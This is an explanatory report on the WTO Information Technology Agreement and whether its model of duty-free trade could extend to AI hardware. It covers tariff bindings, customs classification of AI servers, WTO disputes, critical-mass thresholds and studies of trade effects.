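# The WTO Information Technology Agreement as a model for trade in AI hardware

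## How the agreement works and who wants to apply it to AI hardware

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) is a 1996 trade agreement among some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members negotiate and enforce the rules of world trade. Participants charge no import duty on a list of products that covers computers, telecommunications equipment, semiconductors, the machines that make semiconductors, software and scientific equipment. In 2015 a smaller group of members concluded a second agreement, the ITA expansion or ITA-2, which added 201 products.

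For customs purposes, much of the equipment used for artificial intelligence is ordinary information-technology equipment. Training and running a large AI model requires servers with specialised chips, connected by fast networking equipment. The ITA has covered semiconductors and computers from the start. The WTO Secretariat uses a wider category, AI-enabling goods, which ranges from raw materials to chips and high-performance computing equipment. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* put world trade in these goods at $2.3 trillion in 2023.

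### From a product list to a zero duty

The ITA is a plurilateral agreement, meaning that only some WTO members have joined. Every WTO member, whether or not it has joined, has a schedule, which is a legally binding list of the highest import duty it may charge on each product, called the bound tariff. The duty that customs actually charges is the applied tariff, which may be much lower. Schedules identify products by their numbers in the Harmonized System (HS), the international catalogue of traded goods that customs authorities use to decide which duty applies. A lithium-ion battery, for example, is HS 850760.

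Suppose a country has bound its duty on HS 850760 at 30 per cent but charges 5 per cent. Its government can raise the duty to 30 per cent at any time without breaking its WTO commitments, and a company deciding whether to build a data centre there has to allow for that. Trade lawyers call the gap between the bound and applied rates "water". For the raw materials used in AI hardware, the Secretariat found that low-income economies have an average bound tariff of 45 per cent and an average applied tariff of 7 per cent, compared with 20 and 3 per cent in high-income economies.

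An agreement on the ITA pattern removes both the duty and the "water", the gap between the duty a member charges and the maximum its WTO schedule allows. A group of members agrees on a list of products, and each member cuts its maximum duty on them to zero in its own schedule, immediately or in yearly steps. The cut thus becomes part of the member's ordinary WTO obligations rather than a side contract with the other participants. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, a duty cut given to one member must be given to all. A chip maker in a WTO member that never joined the agreement can therefore ship covered products duty-free into every country that did, while its own government can still charge whatever duty its schedule allows. Participants accept this only if the agreement covers a large enough share of world trade in the products, which negotiators call critical mass.

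Participants also give up "other duties and charges" on the listed goods, so a government cannot replace the tariff with another charge. Some participants think others have tried to do so. In May 2025, participants again complained about Indonesian and Egyptian duties on mobile phones and other IT products, as the WTO reported in *Members seek to broaden ITA participation, examine links with AI and e-commerce*. Indonesia dropped its phone tariffs that September. Egypt still charged an additional 10 per cent in November 2026, and told the other participants that several of its authorities were consulting about it.

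A participant that loses patience can take such a case to WTO dispute settlement, but that threat is weaker than it was. The WTO's Appellate Body has been inactive since 2019, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, noted in its 2026 *Comments to House Ways and Means Trade Subcommittee Regarding Advancing America's Interest*. A government that loses a case can therefore often stall the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody will hear.

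### From 29 participants to 84

Twenty-nine participants launched the ITA at the WTO's first Ministerial Conference, in Singapore. According to the US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, the agreement was signed on 13 December 1996 and took effect on 13 March 1997, with no expiry date. Participants generally had until the start of 2000 to cut tariffs to zero, but seven (Costa Rica, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand) had until 2005 for a few products.

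The agreement also provides for an annual review to add new products, but the list has grown only once. Talks on expanding it began in 2012, according to ITIF's 2023 study *How Expanding the Information Technology Agreement to an “ITA-3” …*. The United States, China and other large economies settled the additional products in July 2015. In November, negotiators met to show one another how quickly each was willing to cut tariffs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Industry groups want WTO’s global tariff-cutting deal for tech products to take effect sooner*. Ministers concluded the deal at Nairobi in December 2015. Cuts began on 1 July 2016, and most of the duties were due to end within three years.

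The 201 additions include touchscreens, satellite-navigation equipment, video game consoles, medical equipment and multi-component chips, a newer type of semiconductor that the 1996 list did not cover. World trade in the added products was worth more than $1.3 trillion a year.

As of November 2026, 84 WTO members take part in the ITA and 56 in its expansion, according to the WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026). Many documents still give the counts as 82 and 53 or 54. New members would add little trade to the original agreement, because its participants already accounted for about 97 per cent of world trade in IT goods when there were 82 of them. The expansion has more room to grow, and both of the year's new requests to join are for it.

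Viet Nam sent the WTO a diplomatic note on 1 April 2026 and announced its decision to the other participants two weeks later. Its next step is to draft a schedule, and it asked for help with this. The Secretariat's training programme lists a *National Workshop on ITA Expansion* to teach Vietnamese officials the rules and work with them on the draft. The state news agency, VNA, reported in *Vietnam updates preparations for negotiations to join Information Technology Agreement expansion* (2026) that the United States, the European Union, China and Japan had all welcomed the move by June. Panama, which already belongs to the 1996 agreement, followed with a note on 26 October. A working group from several Panamanian institutions will prepare its schedule for the existing participants to review.

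Drafting can be difficult for a small administration. At a November 2025 session on joining the agreement, Timor-Leste and Lao PDR described setting up task forces to get their ministries to agree and to choose priority products, according to the WTO's *ITA Committee holds thematic session highlighting ITA's role in digital transformation*.

### What the proposals ask for

Proposals to "expand the ITA" differ in what they would change, and the best-known were not written with AI in mind.

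The call for a third product list, or ITA-3, came from industry. On 16 May 2022, 43 technology associations published a joint statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *Global tech industry calls for another ambitious expansion of ITA …* (2022). They complained that participants had not added any products in seven years, and they wanted more countries to join. They cited the pandemic-era needs for remote work, remote schooling, remote healthcare and vaccine development, as well as climate change. The statement, published six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not mention AI.

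ITIF's 2023 study makes the economic case for adding more than 300 six-digit HS codes, covering over 400 products, that a group of companies had picked out. They include industrial robots, 3D printers, drones, storage batteries, solar cells, patient monitors and parts for semiconductor manufacturing. AI is almost absent from the argument. The executive summary doesn't mention it, and the introduction does so once, in a list of new industries that includes web search and social media. None of the ten proposed product lines with the most trade is a chip or a computer, which makes sense, since participants agreed in 1996 to remove tariffs on those. The ten include switchboards, lithium-ion batteries, insulated cable, colour televisions and catheters. Data centre builders buy plenty of the first three, so an ITA-3 on these lines would lower some of the costs of AI infrastructure. But the list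 was drawn up for other purposes, and someone designing an agreement for AI hardware would not start from it.

ITA-3 has at least some official support. Manuel Teehankee, the Philippines' representative to the WTO, argued at a public forum in Geneva that it would help semiconductor supply chains, Aquino reported in the Manila newspaper BusinessWorld.

In its 2026 comments to Congress, ITIF again urged the United States to support the ITA and preferably to lead its expansion. ITIF gave AI slightly more prominence than before, naming it with data centres, mobile technology and robotics among the applications that cheaper IT goods have made possible. It still did not ask for any product to be added because of AI. It conceded that the Trump administration's tariffs have left the United States "no longer fully compliant" with its ITA commitments, which makes it awkward for the country to lead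 an expansion.

The WTO Secretariat is more interested in widening the ITA's membership than in adding products, and its case centres on AI. The *World Trade Report 2025* argues that joining the ITA and its expansion "could foster more inclusive AI development and deployment" by making hardware cheaper and trade policy more predictable. About 86 per cent of high-income WTO members are in the ITA, against 27 per cent of lower-middle-income members and 5 per cent of low-income ones. On adding products, the report says only that discussions continue. The Secretariat alone is responsible for the report, which does not commit any government.

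Because the agreement already covers so much of the trade, the Secretariat's case rests on the effects within the country that joins rather than on world totals. A university or telephone company in a low-income country pays its own government's duty on a server, and an agreement among other countries will not remove that duty.

China has come closest to asking for the agreement to cover AI products as such. In May 2025 the ITA Committee, where participants meet, agreed to hold three thematic sessions: one on wider participation, one on AI and other new technologies, and one on e-commerce and the digital divide. China and Thailand sponsored the AI session, held on 23 June 2026. China's ambassador, Li Yongjie, told the session that AI cannot work without semiconductors, servers, routers and fibre-optic networks, and that members should encourage the Committee to "study and deliberate on emerging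 AI-enabling products" (Li, 2026, *Opening Remarks by H.E. Ambassador LI Yongjie at the ITA Committee's Thematic Session*, English text). She also asked for more members and for technical help for developing countries.

The Chinese account is firmer. In *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展* (焦, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Li calls on members to actively study how to bring such products into the ITA's product scope. The difference matters to a negotiator because a committee can study AI-enabling products for years without changing the list, whereas a study of how to include them assumes that they should be included. Even in this account, China asked for a study, not negotiations, and Li named no product to add.

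Thailand did not go as far as its co-sponsor. According to 焦, its ambassador, Pimchanok Pitfield, praised zero tariffs as a driver of the telecommunications and technology industries, then moved on to AI readiness, data governance, intellectual property and international standards. Experts from industry, universities and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, also spoke. Five months later, the WTO's summary of the Committee's 19 November meeting covered new members, Egypt's phone duties, non-tariff barriers and old disputes over how to classify certain products, but included nothing about work towards an AI list.

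Nobody appears to have proposed a separate AI-hardware pact on the ITA's model. The closest proposal is a WTO "Innovation Trade Agreement", an idea ITIF repeated to Congress in 2026. It would remove tariffs on advanced-technology products generally, with nothing specific to AI, and would combine the goods covered by the ITA, an existing pharmaceuticals agreement and a proposed environmental goods agreement.

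ITIF's position also contains a tension that a designer would have to resolve. In the same comments, ITIF describes strict MFN rules as inadequate for dealing with China and suggests that the United States could grant MFN treatment year by year, with conditions. The ITA depends on unconditional MFN treatment, and China is one of its largest participants. An agreement that removed duties on AI hardware only for friendly countries would therefore not follow the ITA model.

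### Import duties only

The ITA binds import duties and similar charges at the border, but it does not oblige anyone to sell. A participant that charges nothing on an AI chip has kept its commitment even if no chips arrive, and an exporting government that refuses to license the sale does not breach the ITA.

Rules outside the ITA cover some export measures. The WTO economists, who discuss this subject separately from the ITA, explain that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's basic treaty on goods, limits quantitative export restrictions, but that only a few members have made binding commitments on export taxes. A zero duty also does not address testing requirements, certification and other non-tariff barriers. The ITA Committee is still surveying its participants to find out which of these barriers matter most.

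This matters most for China's request. When she asked for the study in a speech, Li listed "unilateral export controls" among the severe strains on hardware supply chains. If participants took up her suggestion and added every AI-enabling product she might have in mind to the agreement, importers would no longer pay duty on those products, but the export controls would remain.

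## Choosing the products and writing them into tariff schedules

A zero duty helps an importer only if a customs officer can match the goods to the agreement's list. Many IT products had no settled classification in the Harmonized System in 1996, so the negotiators named products in two ways, by customs code and by description.

### Codes and descriptions

Attachment A of the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), the founding text of the ITA, lists HS codes. Participants remove the duty on everything under a listed code unless it has the prefix "ex", which means that only part of the code is covered. For example, "ex 8504 40" covers power converters for computers and telecommunications equipment but not converters for other machines.

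Attachment B describes 13 products in words, including computers, network equipment and set-top boxes. Participants must give these products duty-free treatment "wherever they are classified in the HS". A note in Attachment A requires the same treatment for 42 kinds of chip-making machines and parts.

Each participant then writes the list into its own schedule. Where the agreement covers only part of a code, the participant creates a separate line in its national tariff. For products defined by description, it attaches an annex naming each product and the codes its customs service uses. All other participants must approve the draft. Every WTO member then has three months to object before the Director-General certifies the change.

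Codes are easy to apply, and they cover new products without renegotiation. In 1996, Attachment A included "transmission apparatus incorporating reception apparatus", the code for mobile phones, so it covered the iPhone when it came out a decade later. But the World Customs Organization (WCO), which maintains the HS, revises the codes every few years, splitting some and merging others. ITIF counted 144 codes for the original ITA in the 2007 edition of the HS and 223 after converting them to the 2017 edition. It conceded that the conversion left "some degree of unavoidable error".

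Product descriptions remain usable when tariff codes are renumbered, but they become outdated as technology changes. Attachment B still provides duty-free entry for Zipdrive cartridges and cathode-ray-tube computer monitors. Each customs service must also decide which code a described product belongs under. According to the WTO's *15 Years of the Information Technology Agreement* (2012), participants' schedules placed "computers" under 16 different codes. One of these was 8711, the heading for motorcycles, presumably by mistake.

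The 2015 expansion lists 191 entries by code and 10 by description. It also requires each schedule to state the "wherever they are classified" promise in a headnote, because not every participant had copied that promise into its ITA schedule. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2016) reproduces the expansion's text.

### An AI server, part by part

The GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet containing 18 computing trays and cooling, power and networking equipment. Each tray has two central processors and four graphics processors. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified the whole cabinet as a computer processing unit under HS 8471.50, with an ordinary duty of zero. The ITA has covered that code from the start.

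Attachment A lists every subdivision of 8471, the computer heading. This breadth is useful because customs services disagree about how to classify servers. Britain's tax authority put a rack server in 8471.90, as HMRC's *Information for ruling 600012079* (2024) records. The US customs agency chose 8471.50 for a server in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). Both codes are on the list, so the disagreement does not affect ITA coverage, as it would have if the negotiators had listed only 8471.50.

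The cooling and power equipment inside the cabinet enters at zero as part of the server. Shipped separately, each component needs its own code.

| Component | HS code | Agreement that covers it | On ITIF's ITA-3 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete server, or one computing tray | 8471.50 | ITA | Already covered |
| Accelerator board | 8473.30 | ITA | Already covered |
| Processor chip | 8542.31 | ITA and expansion | Already covered |
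| Memory chip | 8542.32 | ITA and expansion | Already covered |
| Switches and routers | 8517.62 | ITA for computer networks; expansion for the whole code | Already covered |
| Optical-fibre cable | 8544.70 | ITA | Already covered |
| Loose optical fibres and bundles | 9001.10 | Neither | Yes |
| Fans for processors and servers | 8414.59 | Expansion | Already covered |
| Air conditioners | 8415 | Neither | Only units without refrigeration |
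| Power supplies | 8504.40 | ITA for computers and telecoms; expansion for the whole code | Already covered |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 8507.60 | Neither | Yes |
| Switchboards | 8537.10 | Neither | Yes |
| Largest transformers | 8504.23 | Neither | No |
| Empty server cabinet | 9403.10 | Neither | Yes |
| Chip-making machines | 8486 | ITA for named machines; expansion for the whole heading | Already covered |

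US customs rulings support the entry for accelerator boards. *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) treated a unit that plugs into a server to speed up AI work as a computer part, and *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) did the same for a graphics processor.

A cabinet full of servers counts as a computer, but the agency ruled in *The tariff classification and country of origin of computer server cabinets* (2026) that an empty one is furniture, which neither agreement covers.

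The codes for products on the list can change, as they did for chip-making machines. The 1996 edition of the HS had no heading for these machines, so the negotiators picked them out of a dozen or more headings, including the one for miscellaneous machinery. The 2007 edition gave them heading 8486, and the expansion covers all of that heading.

Products that only the expansion covers, such as server fans, are duty-free in fewer places. Egypt, India and Indonesia have joined the ITA but not the expansion, and they have not promised to make those fans duty-free.

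### What an AI list would add

The WTO Secretariat's annex of AI-enabling goods is the closest thing to an official list of AI products. It contains 104 six-digit codes but does not mark which of them the ITA covers. A rough comparison with the two agreements suggests that they cover 46 codes in full, 15 in part and 43 not at all. They at least partly cover all 13 codes that the Secretariat classes as equipment, including computers, network gear and chip-making machines. They cover none of the 19 codes for raw materials and processed chemicals. Coverage of the other 72 codes, which are for intermediate inputs, is mixed.

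Members of both agreements therefore already admit the computing hardware and the main chipmaking machines duty-free. An AI-specific list would add gases, acids and metals for chip factories; pumps and valves; and electrical and cooling equipment for data centres. ITIF's proposed ITA-3 includes 20 of the 43 missing codes, among them those for refined silicon, gallium, germanium and optical fibre. It leaves out argon, hydrofluoric acid and palladium.

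Neither list would make a good first draft. The Secretariat took its semiconductor and component codes from comments that the US Semiconductor Industry Association filed with the US government, and the same association helped to fund ITIF's study. The annex therefore covers what a chip factory buys well but leaves out data-centre equipment such as batteries, air conditioners and server cabinets. Some of its explanations also do not match their codes. For example, it describes optical-fibre cables as capacitors.

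Many of the missing codes are also far too broad to free from duty as they stand. The Secretariat includes women's track suits because cleanroom clothing shares their code, and a government that protects its clothing industry will not give up that duty for the sake of AI. The expansion dealt with this problem by covering fans "of a kind used solely or principally" for cooling processors and similar equipment, and the same wording could separate cleanroom suits from track suits. That wording would work badly for "AI chips", since a customs officer looking at a graphics card cannot tell whether the buyer will train a model or play games. It is safer to cover whole headings for chips and servers.

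An AI list could cover machines that do not yet have an obvious tariff code. Attachment B defines a computer as a machine that the user can program freely, and it excludes machines with a "specific function other than data processing". The heading of the US agency's ruling on *Protest and Application for Further Review No 4701-2018-100232* (2019) places a bitcoin-mining machine in 8543.70, a catch-all code for electrical machines. The two agreements cover only a few named items in that code. A device built to run a single AI model might be classified there too, and negotiators could prevent that by describing such devices in the list now.

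Participants in an AI hardware agreement would still have to agree on a package of products. ITA participants first tried to lengthen that agreement's list in 1998, when they exchanged 14 sets of proposals. The EU and the United States disagreed over photocopiers. Malaysia wanted consumer electronics included and threatened to hold back printed circuit boards if they were not, while India objected to radar and navigation equipment. By December, 35 of the 44 participants had accepted the chairman's package, but additions required consensus and the talks failed. Seventeen years later, the participants willing to add products did so through a separate agreement.

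### Three products that gained new functions

A product can also lose duty-free treatment without anyone amending the list. In 2008 the United States, Japan and Taiwan brought cases DS375, DS376 and DS377 against the EU, which was charging duties of 6 to 14 per cent on certain flat-panel displays, set-top boxes and multifunction printers. The EU argued that new functions made these different products from the ones it had freed from duty. The complainants replied that they were the same products with improvements. The panel, whose findings the WTO summarised in 2012, examined the EU's schedule product by product.

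The displays had digital sockets that could connect them to a computer or other equipment, such as a DVD player. EU rules classified them under a dutiable heading for video monitors. The panel found that some of these screens still met the description of flat panel displays in the EU's schedule, or fell under its duty-free code for computer input and output units, so the EU could not require its customs services to charge duty on those screens.

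The EU argued that a set-top box with a hard disk was a video recorder. It also read "modem" in the Attachment B description narrowly, which excluded boxes that connect to the internet through an Ethernet cable. The panel rejected both arguments. It found that a box that records is still a set-top box if that remains its essential character, and that Ethernet, wireless and ISDN connections satisfy the description. As the drafters of Attachment B had intended, the description covered the boxes even though the WCO had classified them in 2005 as television receivers, under a code that Attachment A does not contain. The United States also argued that four duty-free codes in the EU schedule covered the boxes, but it did not prove this.

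The panel decided the dispute over the printers, which also scan, copy and in some cases fax, on the basis of the codes. The EU had treated some of them as photocopiers, using a code that the 1996 negotiators had left off the list. The panel held that scanning a page and printing it digitally is not photocopying, so the machines could never belong under that code. It classified those that work with a computer as computer output units and the others as fax machines, both of which are duty-free.

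The EU did not appeal. WTO members adopted the report in September 2010, two years after setting up the panel. A drafter can avoid some of these arguments by stating which extra functions do not disqualify a product. Attachment B does this for computers, which qualify "whether or not" they can also process telephone or television signals.

### India's schedule and the missing appeal stage

India's dispute began with the renumbering of the HS. When the WCO issues a new edition, WTO members restate their schedules in the new codes, which is not supposed to change what they have promised. India's schedule, restated in the 2007 edition, had a zero duty for mobile phones, but India began charging duty on them in 2017, and the rate reached 20 per cent in 2018. It also taxed phone parts and some network equipment. The EU, Japan and Taiwan complained in 2019 (DS582, DS584 and DS588).

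India argued mainly that it had accepted the ITA as it stood in 1996 and had no obligations on products that came later, and that the zero duties in its restated schedule were partly a mistake. It said officials had moved the old commitments into new, wider tariff codes without noticing that they were committing India to more. India had tried to correct the schedule in 2018, but other members had objected.

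India based its claim of error on Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under that article, a state can escape a treaty commitment if it was mistaken about a fact or situation that formed an essential basis of its consent, unless it contributed to the error or the circumstances should have alerted it.

The panels rejected both arguments in April 2023. They held that India's obligations are set out in its WTO schedule and that the ITA does not limit them to the technology of 1996. They also found that India had not met the conditions of Article 48. For anyone drafting an AI list, the ruling makes restating the codes as important as the original negotiation. A government that does not check each new edition line by line may bind itself to more than it intended, and it will have trouble reversing the commitment.

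India has not had to comply because a panel report binds the parties only once WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. India appealed the Japanese case in May 2023 and the EU case that December. In the third case, India and Taiwan repeatedly asked for more time before members considered the report. The appeals cannot be heard because each needs three judges, and the Appellate Body has too few after the United States blocked new appointments for years. Meanwhile, the complainants cannot obtain WTO permission to retaliate.

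The EU, Japan and some other members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration instead. India and the United States did not join them. The founders of an AI-hardware agreement could require participants to accept such arbitration. Otherwise a participant that reimposes a duty can keep it even after losing its case.

### What the Committee can settle

Participants now rely more on persuasion in the ITA Committee, which has sometimes worked. In 2005 Japan objected to Indonesian and Thai duties on digital cameras that could also record video, and both countries removed the duties after several rounds of talks. Taiwan restored duty-free treatment for a type of resistor after a WCO ruling and further discussion.

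According to the WTO, several participants at the Committee's November 2026 meeting again described Egypt's additional duty on mobile phones as apparently inconsistent with its WTO commitments. Egypt said it was open to bilateral talks.

The Committee has been even slower with the 55 products defined by description. Participants had differed in how they classified each one, and 80 per cent were chip-making machines or their parts. Customs experts began work on a common classification in 1997. In 2011 the chairman proposed a decision on the 18 easiest products, but by then the 2007 edition of the HS had changed 16 of the codes involved.

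Some of these products still have no agreed classification. China, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted new technical papers before the November 2026 meeting, where participants discussed soon adopting a decision on the less controversial products. Technical experts will meet separately to discuss the harder ones.

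## Bringing countries in: the threshold, the legal form and the expected gains

If the participants in an AI-hardware agreement stopped taxing imported switchboards, the MFN rule would require them to admit Brazilian switchboards duty-free too, even if Brazil stayed out and kept taxing theirs. Every government therefore has a reason to let others sign first, which economists call free riding. The founders of the ITA limited it by agreeing that nobody would have to cut duties until enough countries had joined.

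### The 90 per cent condition

The 1996 agreement was to take effect only if participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in IT products, so a government could sign early without the risk of cutting its duties alone. Nine more countries signed by the March 1997 deadline and took the total past that mark (Henn and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan, 2015, *The Layers of the IT Agreement's Trade Impact*). Countries that stayed out still benefited from the lower duties without cutting their own, but they accounted for at most about a tenth of the trade.

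Many later members had less choice about joining. Henn and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan count 13 economies, including China, that joined mainly because they were entering the WTO, and another 15 that joined on their way into the EU or a trade agreement with the United States. Viet Nam and Panama, which both asked to join the expansion in 2026, first joined the ITA in this way.

### How negotiators settled the expansion

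In May 2012 Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States proposed a longer product list. *Tariff Cuts, Policy Uncertainty, and the Force of Many* (Chochua and Iodice, 2026) reports that negotiators had a draft of about 357 six-digit product codes within months, but disagreed over LCD panels and machine tools and suspended the talks in July 2013. Another attempt failed that November.

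The United States and China spent the next year working on their differences bilaterally. In November 2014 President Obama announced that they had reached an understanding. By then the talks had 54 participants, which accounted for roughly 90 per cent of world trade in the products, according to the White House's *Supporting Economic Growth at Home and Abroad by Eliminating Trade Barriers*. The deal would remove duties of up to 25 per cent on newer semiconductors and up to 30 per cent on solid-state drives, which data centres use for storage.

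Finishing the expansion still took another year. Roberto Azevêdo, then the WTO's Director-General, helped settle a shorter list of products in 2015 by focusing on those with broad support. China then asked to spread its tariff cuts over five to seven years for more than half of its products, including advanced semiconductors, as ITIF (2016) complained. It also wanted a clause suspending the whole agreement if participation fell below critical mass. The other participants rejected that clause but accepted a compromise. Inside Trade's *Countries Reach ITA Expansion Deal After Compromise On 'Critical Mass'* (2015) describes it as a non-binding promise to hold discussions if participation fell below that level.

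Most tariff cuts came in four equal steps between July 2016 and January 2019. Albania, Malaysia and the Philippines had seven years to complete the cuts for some products. Negotiators rejected safeguards, which would have let a government restore a duty when imports surged. *Critical Mass Agreements* (2017) says the talks succeeded partly because they concentrated on tariffs and the result did not depend on agreement about other trade subjects. But about 30 of the 80 ITA members stayed out.

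The founders of an AI-hardware agreement should reconsider the clause China wanted. The United States already falls short of full compliance with the ITA because of its tariffs, and a promise to talk gives the other participants no right to suspend their own tariff cuts. But with an automatic trigger, a company planning a data centre could no longer rely on the zero duty, because a large country elsewhere might leave the agreement.

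### Could it work without the United States, China or Taiwan?

With a threshold of 90 per cent, any economy that has more than a tenth of the trade can prevent an agreement by staying out. Trade lawyers often cite a threshold of 80 per cent, but Chochua and Iodice say this figure has no economic foundation. They estimate that joint tariff cuts start to bring extra benefits once participants account for about 66 per cent of world imports of a product.

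They attribute the extra benefits to competition among exporters. When one country cuts its duty, foreign suppliers crowd into that market and drive prices down, so each sells less there than one would expect from the duty cut alone. This crowding matters less when several large markets open together, because exporters gain better access to all of them.

To test this, Chochua and Iodice used the ten expansion products that the negotiators had defined in words. Customs services disagreed about which codes covered these products. The United States classified polishing pads for silicon wafers as chip-making machinery, the EU and China classified them as textiles, and Canada removed the duty on both codes. As a result, the number of countries that removed the duty on a given code ranged from one to 50. Imports responded more strongly when the countries removing the duty had a larger share of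 the world market.

The 66 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. It falls to about 61 per cent without a statistical control for differences between products listed by code and those listed by description. Customs services also classify one product, multi-component chips, under more than 60 codes. Where only one or two countries removed tariffs on a code, it may have contained hardly any of these chips, in which case imports under it would have barely changed however many countries had done so.

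The estimate is a rough guide to how much an agreement would depend on the large economies. Participants in the expansion bought 82 to 83 per cent of world imports of the products it covers. That share could fall by about 16 percentage points before reaching the threshold. The United States and China together buy nearly a quarter of the world's goods imports, so if their share of AI hardware imports is similar, an agreement might still meet the threshold if one of them stayed out, but not if both did.

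Taiwan is a smaller market, so its absence would hardly affect a test based on imports. It matters as a seller because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. If it stayed out, participants would be opening their markets to it without getting anything in return.

However, all three have already promised zero duties on chips and computers under the ITA. The threshold matters for the products that an AI list would add, such as batteries, switchboards and refined gallium. China is a leading producer of all of these. If it stayed out, its exports would enter every participant's market duty-free while it kept its own duties, and few governments would accept those terms. An agreement on these products therefore probably needs China, whatever its share of world imports.

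### Why outsiders can't block the tariff cuts

ITA participants do not need permission from the other WTO members, because each participant lowers the maximum duties in its own schedule. Other members can object when the WTO reviews a change, as they did when India tried to withdraw zero duties in 2018. But they have little reason to object to a reduction, since it benefits their exporters and the review concerns whether the new text records the change correctly.

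Rules that cover all members are much easier to block. From 1998, WTO members repeatedly renewed a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software and films. It expired on 30 March 2026, at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé. According to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. USTR is the US government's trade office and an interested party. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to a disagreement over how long the extension should last.

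The moratorium had lapsed once before, between 1999 and 2001. This time, the United States and several other countries promised on 2 April to keep observing it among themselves (Kanth 2026, in *WTO*). The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, met in October but reached no decision on it.

A separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce also bans these duties among its 67 participants, which the consultancy PwC (2026) estimates represent about 70 per cent of world trade. The participants want to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which holds agreements that bind only some members, because a tariff schedule lists physical goods by customs code and has no obvious line for a file sent over the internet, and because the agreement also contains rules on other subjects. Adding it requires consensus, which India and other members have withheld.

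The participants announced interim arrangements in March and asked the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to act as depositary, the official who receives ratifications, and she accepted. In July, India asked on what institutional basis the arrangements operated. Pakistan did not object to the contents but opposed using the WTO's staff and institutions without the members' approval. The United States said the deal "is not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Okonjo-Iweala replied that WTO rules did not prevent her from acting.

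The argument continued at the General Council in October, where the United States said she had no authority to serve as depositary and the EU defended her. The United States also repeated that it wants to reform the MFN principle itself, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports.

This is a strong reason to limit an AI hardware agreement to tariffs. If its founders also wanted common rules on export licences or binding arbitration of disputes, they would probably need a second document outside their schedules, and that document could face the same objections.

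### What earlier tariff cuts did to trade

The best evidence on the gains comes from statistical studies of the two existing agreements. An early study by Mann and Liu found that signatories imported 14 per cent more ITA products than countries outside the WTO. It used totals for each country and data only up to 2003, too early to show the effect of China's accession.

Henn and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan extended the analysis to 2012 and looked at individual products, using other electronics and machinery for comparison. They found that each percentage-point cut in a duty raised imports by only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent, but that removing the duty entirely added a further 10 to 13 per cent. On these figures, a country that cut a duty from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would import about 1.4 per cent more, while one that cut it to zero would import 12 to 15 per cent more. They attribute the additional increase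 to a zero duty also removing paperwork and delay at the border.

One study found that joining the ITA increased imports by another 8 to 10 per cent, mainly among its founders. It attributes this increase to commitment, because suppliers are more willing to invest in a market when the government cannot easily bring the duty back.

Henn and Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan found that countries that joined as a by-product of some larger aim, such as WTO membership, were the only ones whose exports of ITA products rose in absolute terms, by 8 per cent. They bought more foreign parts and assembled more finished goods, and China did best. This surprised some critics, who had predicted that countries joining late would gain least because they had no say in the negotiations. Countries that were remote or had weak institutions, poor education or a difficult business environment struggled to benefit.

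*Peeling away the layers* (Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn, 2018), the later version of the study, treats these late joiners as a natural experiment, since expected growth in their electronics industries was not why they signed. This answers one objection well, but the same countries were entering the WTO, the EU or a US trade agreement at around the same time. The comparison with other machinery only partly separates the ITA's effect from the effects of those larger changes.

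For the 2015 expansion, Chochua and Iodice compared the covered products with 151 codes from ITIF's proposed ITA-3 list, similar goods that the negotiators had left out. By 2019, imports of the covered products into participating countries were roughly 4 to 6 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. In the central estimate of 4.3 per cent, lower duties account for 1.3 percentage points and lower legal maximums for 1.1. Chochua and Iodice interpret the remaining 2 points, which the tariff changes do not explain, as the benefit of acting together. The results hold when they leave out the United States and China, whose trade war began in 2018.

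The two pairs of economists disagree about whether cutting a duty all the way to zero has a special effect. Chochua and Iodice found no significant jump in imports when a duty disappeared completely. They suggest that the earlier estimate may partly reflect the effect of lower legal maximums, or that customs procedures have become less burdensome since the 1990s. A government deciding whether to join today should give more weight to the newer estimate and not count on a 10 per cent increase in imports from removing a duty that is already small.

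### ITIF's forecast for an ITA-3

ITIF estimates that adding its 400 or more products to the ITA would raise world output by a cumulative $766 billion over ten years if all 82 countries then in the agreement took part. About $543 billion of that would come from the EU and the 13 other ITA members that ITIF analysed individually.

The model assumes that lower duties reduce prices, that businesses then buy more technology, and that the technology makes the whole economy more productive. Most of the result depends on the last assumption. ITIF also published the income tax each country would collect on its extra output, as a share of the duties it would give up. The table's figures for duties given up and for extra output per dollar of lost duty are calculated from that share.

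| Country | Extra output ($ billion) | Duty given up ($ billion) | Extra output per $1 of duty | Share of lost duty recovered in income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 208.0 | 8.5 | $25 | 288% |
| China | 147.3 | 4.2 | $35 | 190% |
| India | 101.2 | 4.1 | $25 | 192% |
| Kenya | 3.2 | 0.09 | $36 | 249% |
| Thailand | 5.5 | 0.90 | $6 | 35% |
| Viet Nam | 2.0 | 0.51 | $4 | 23% |

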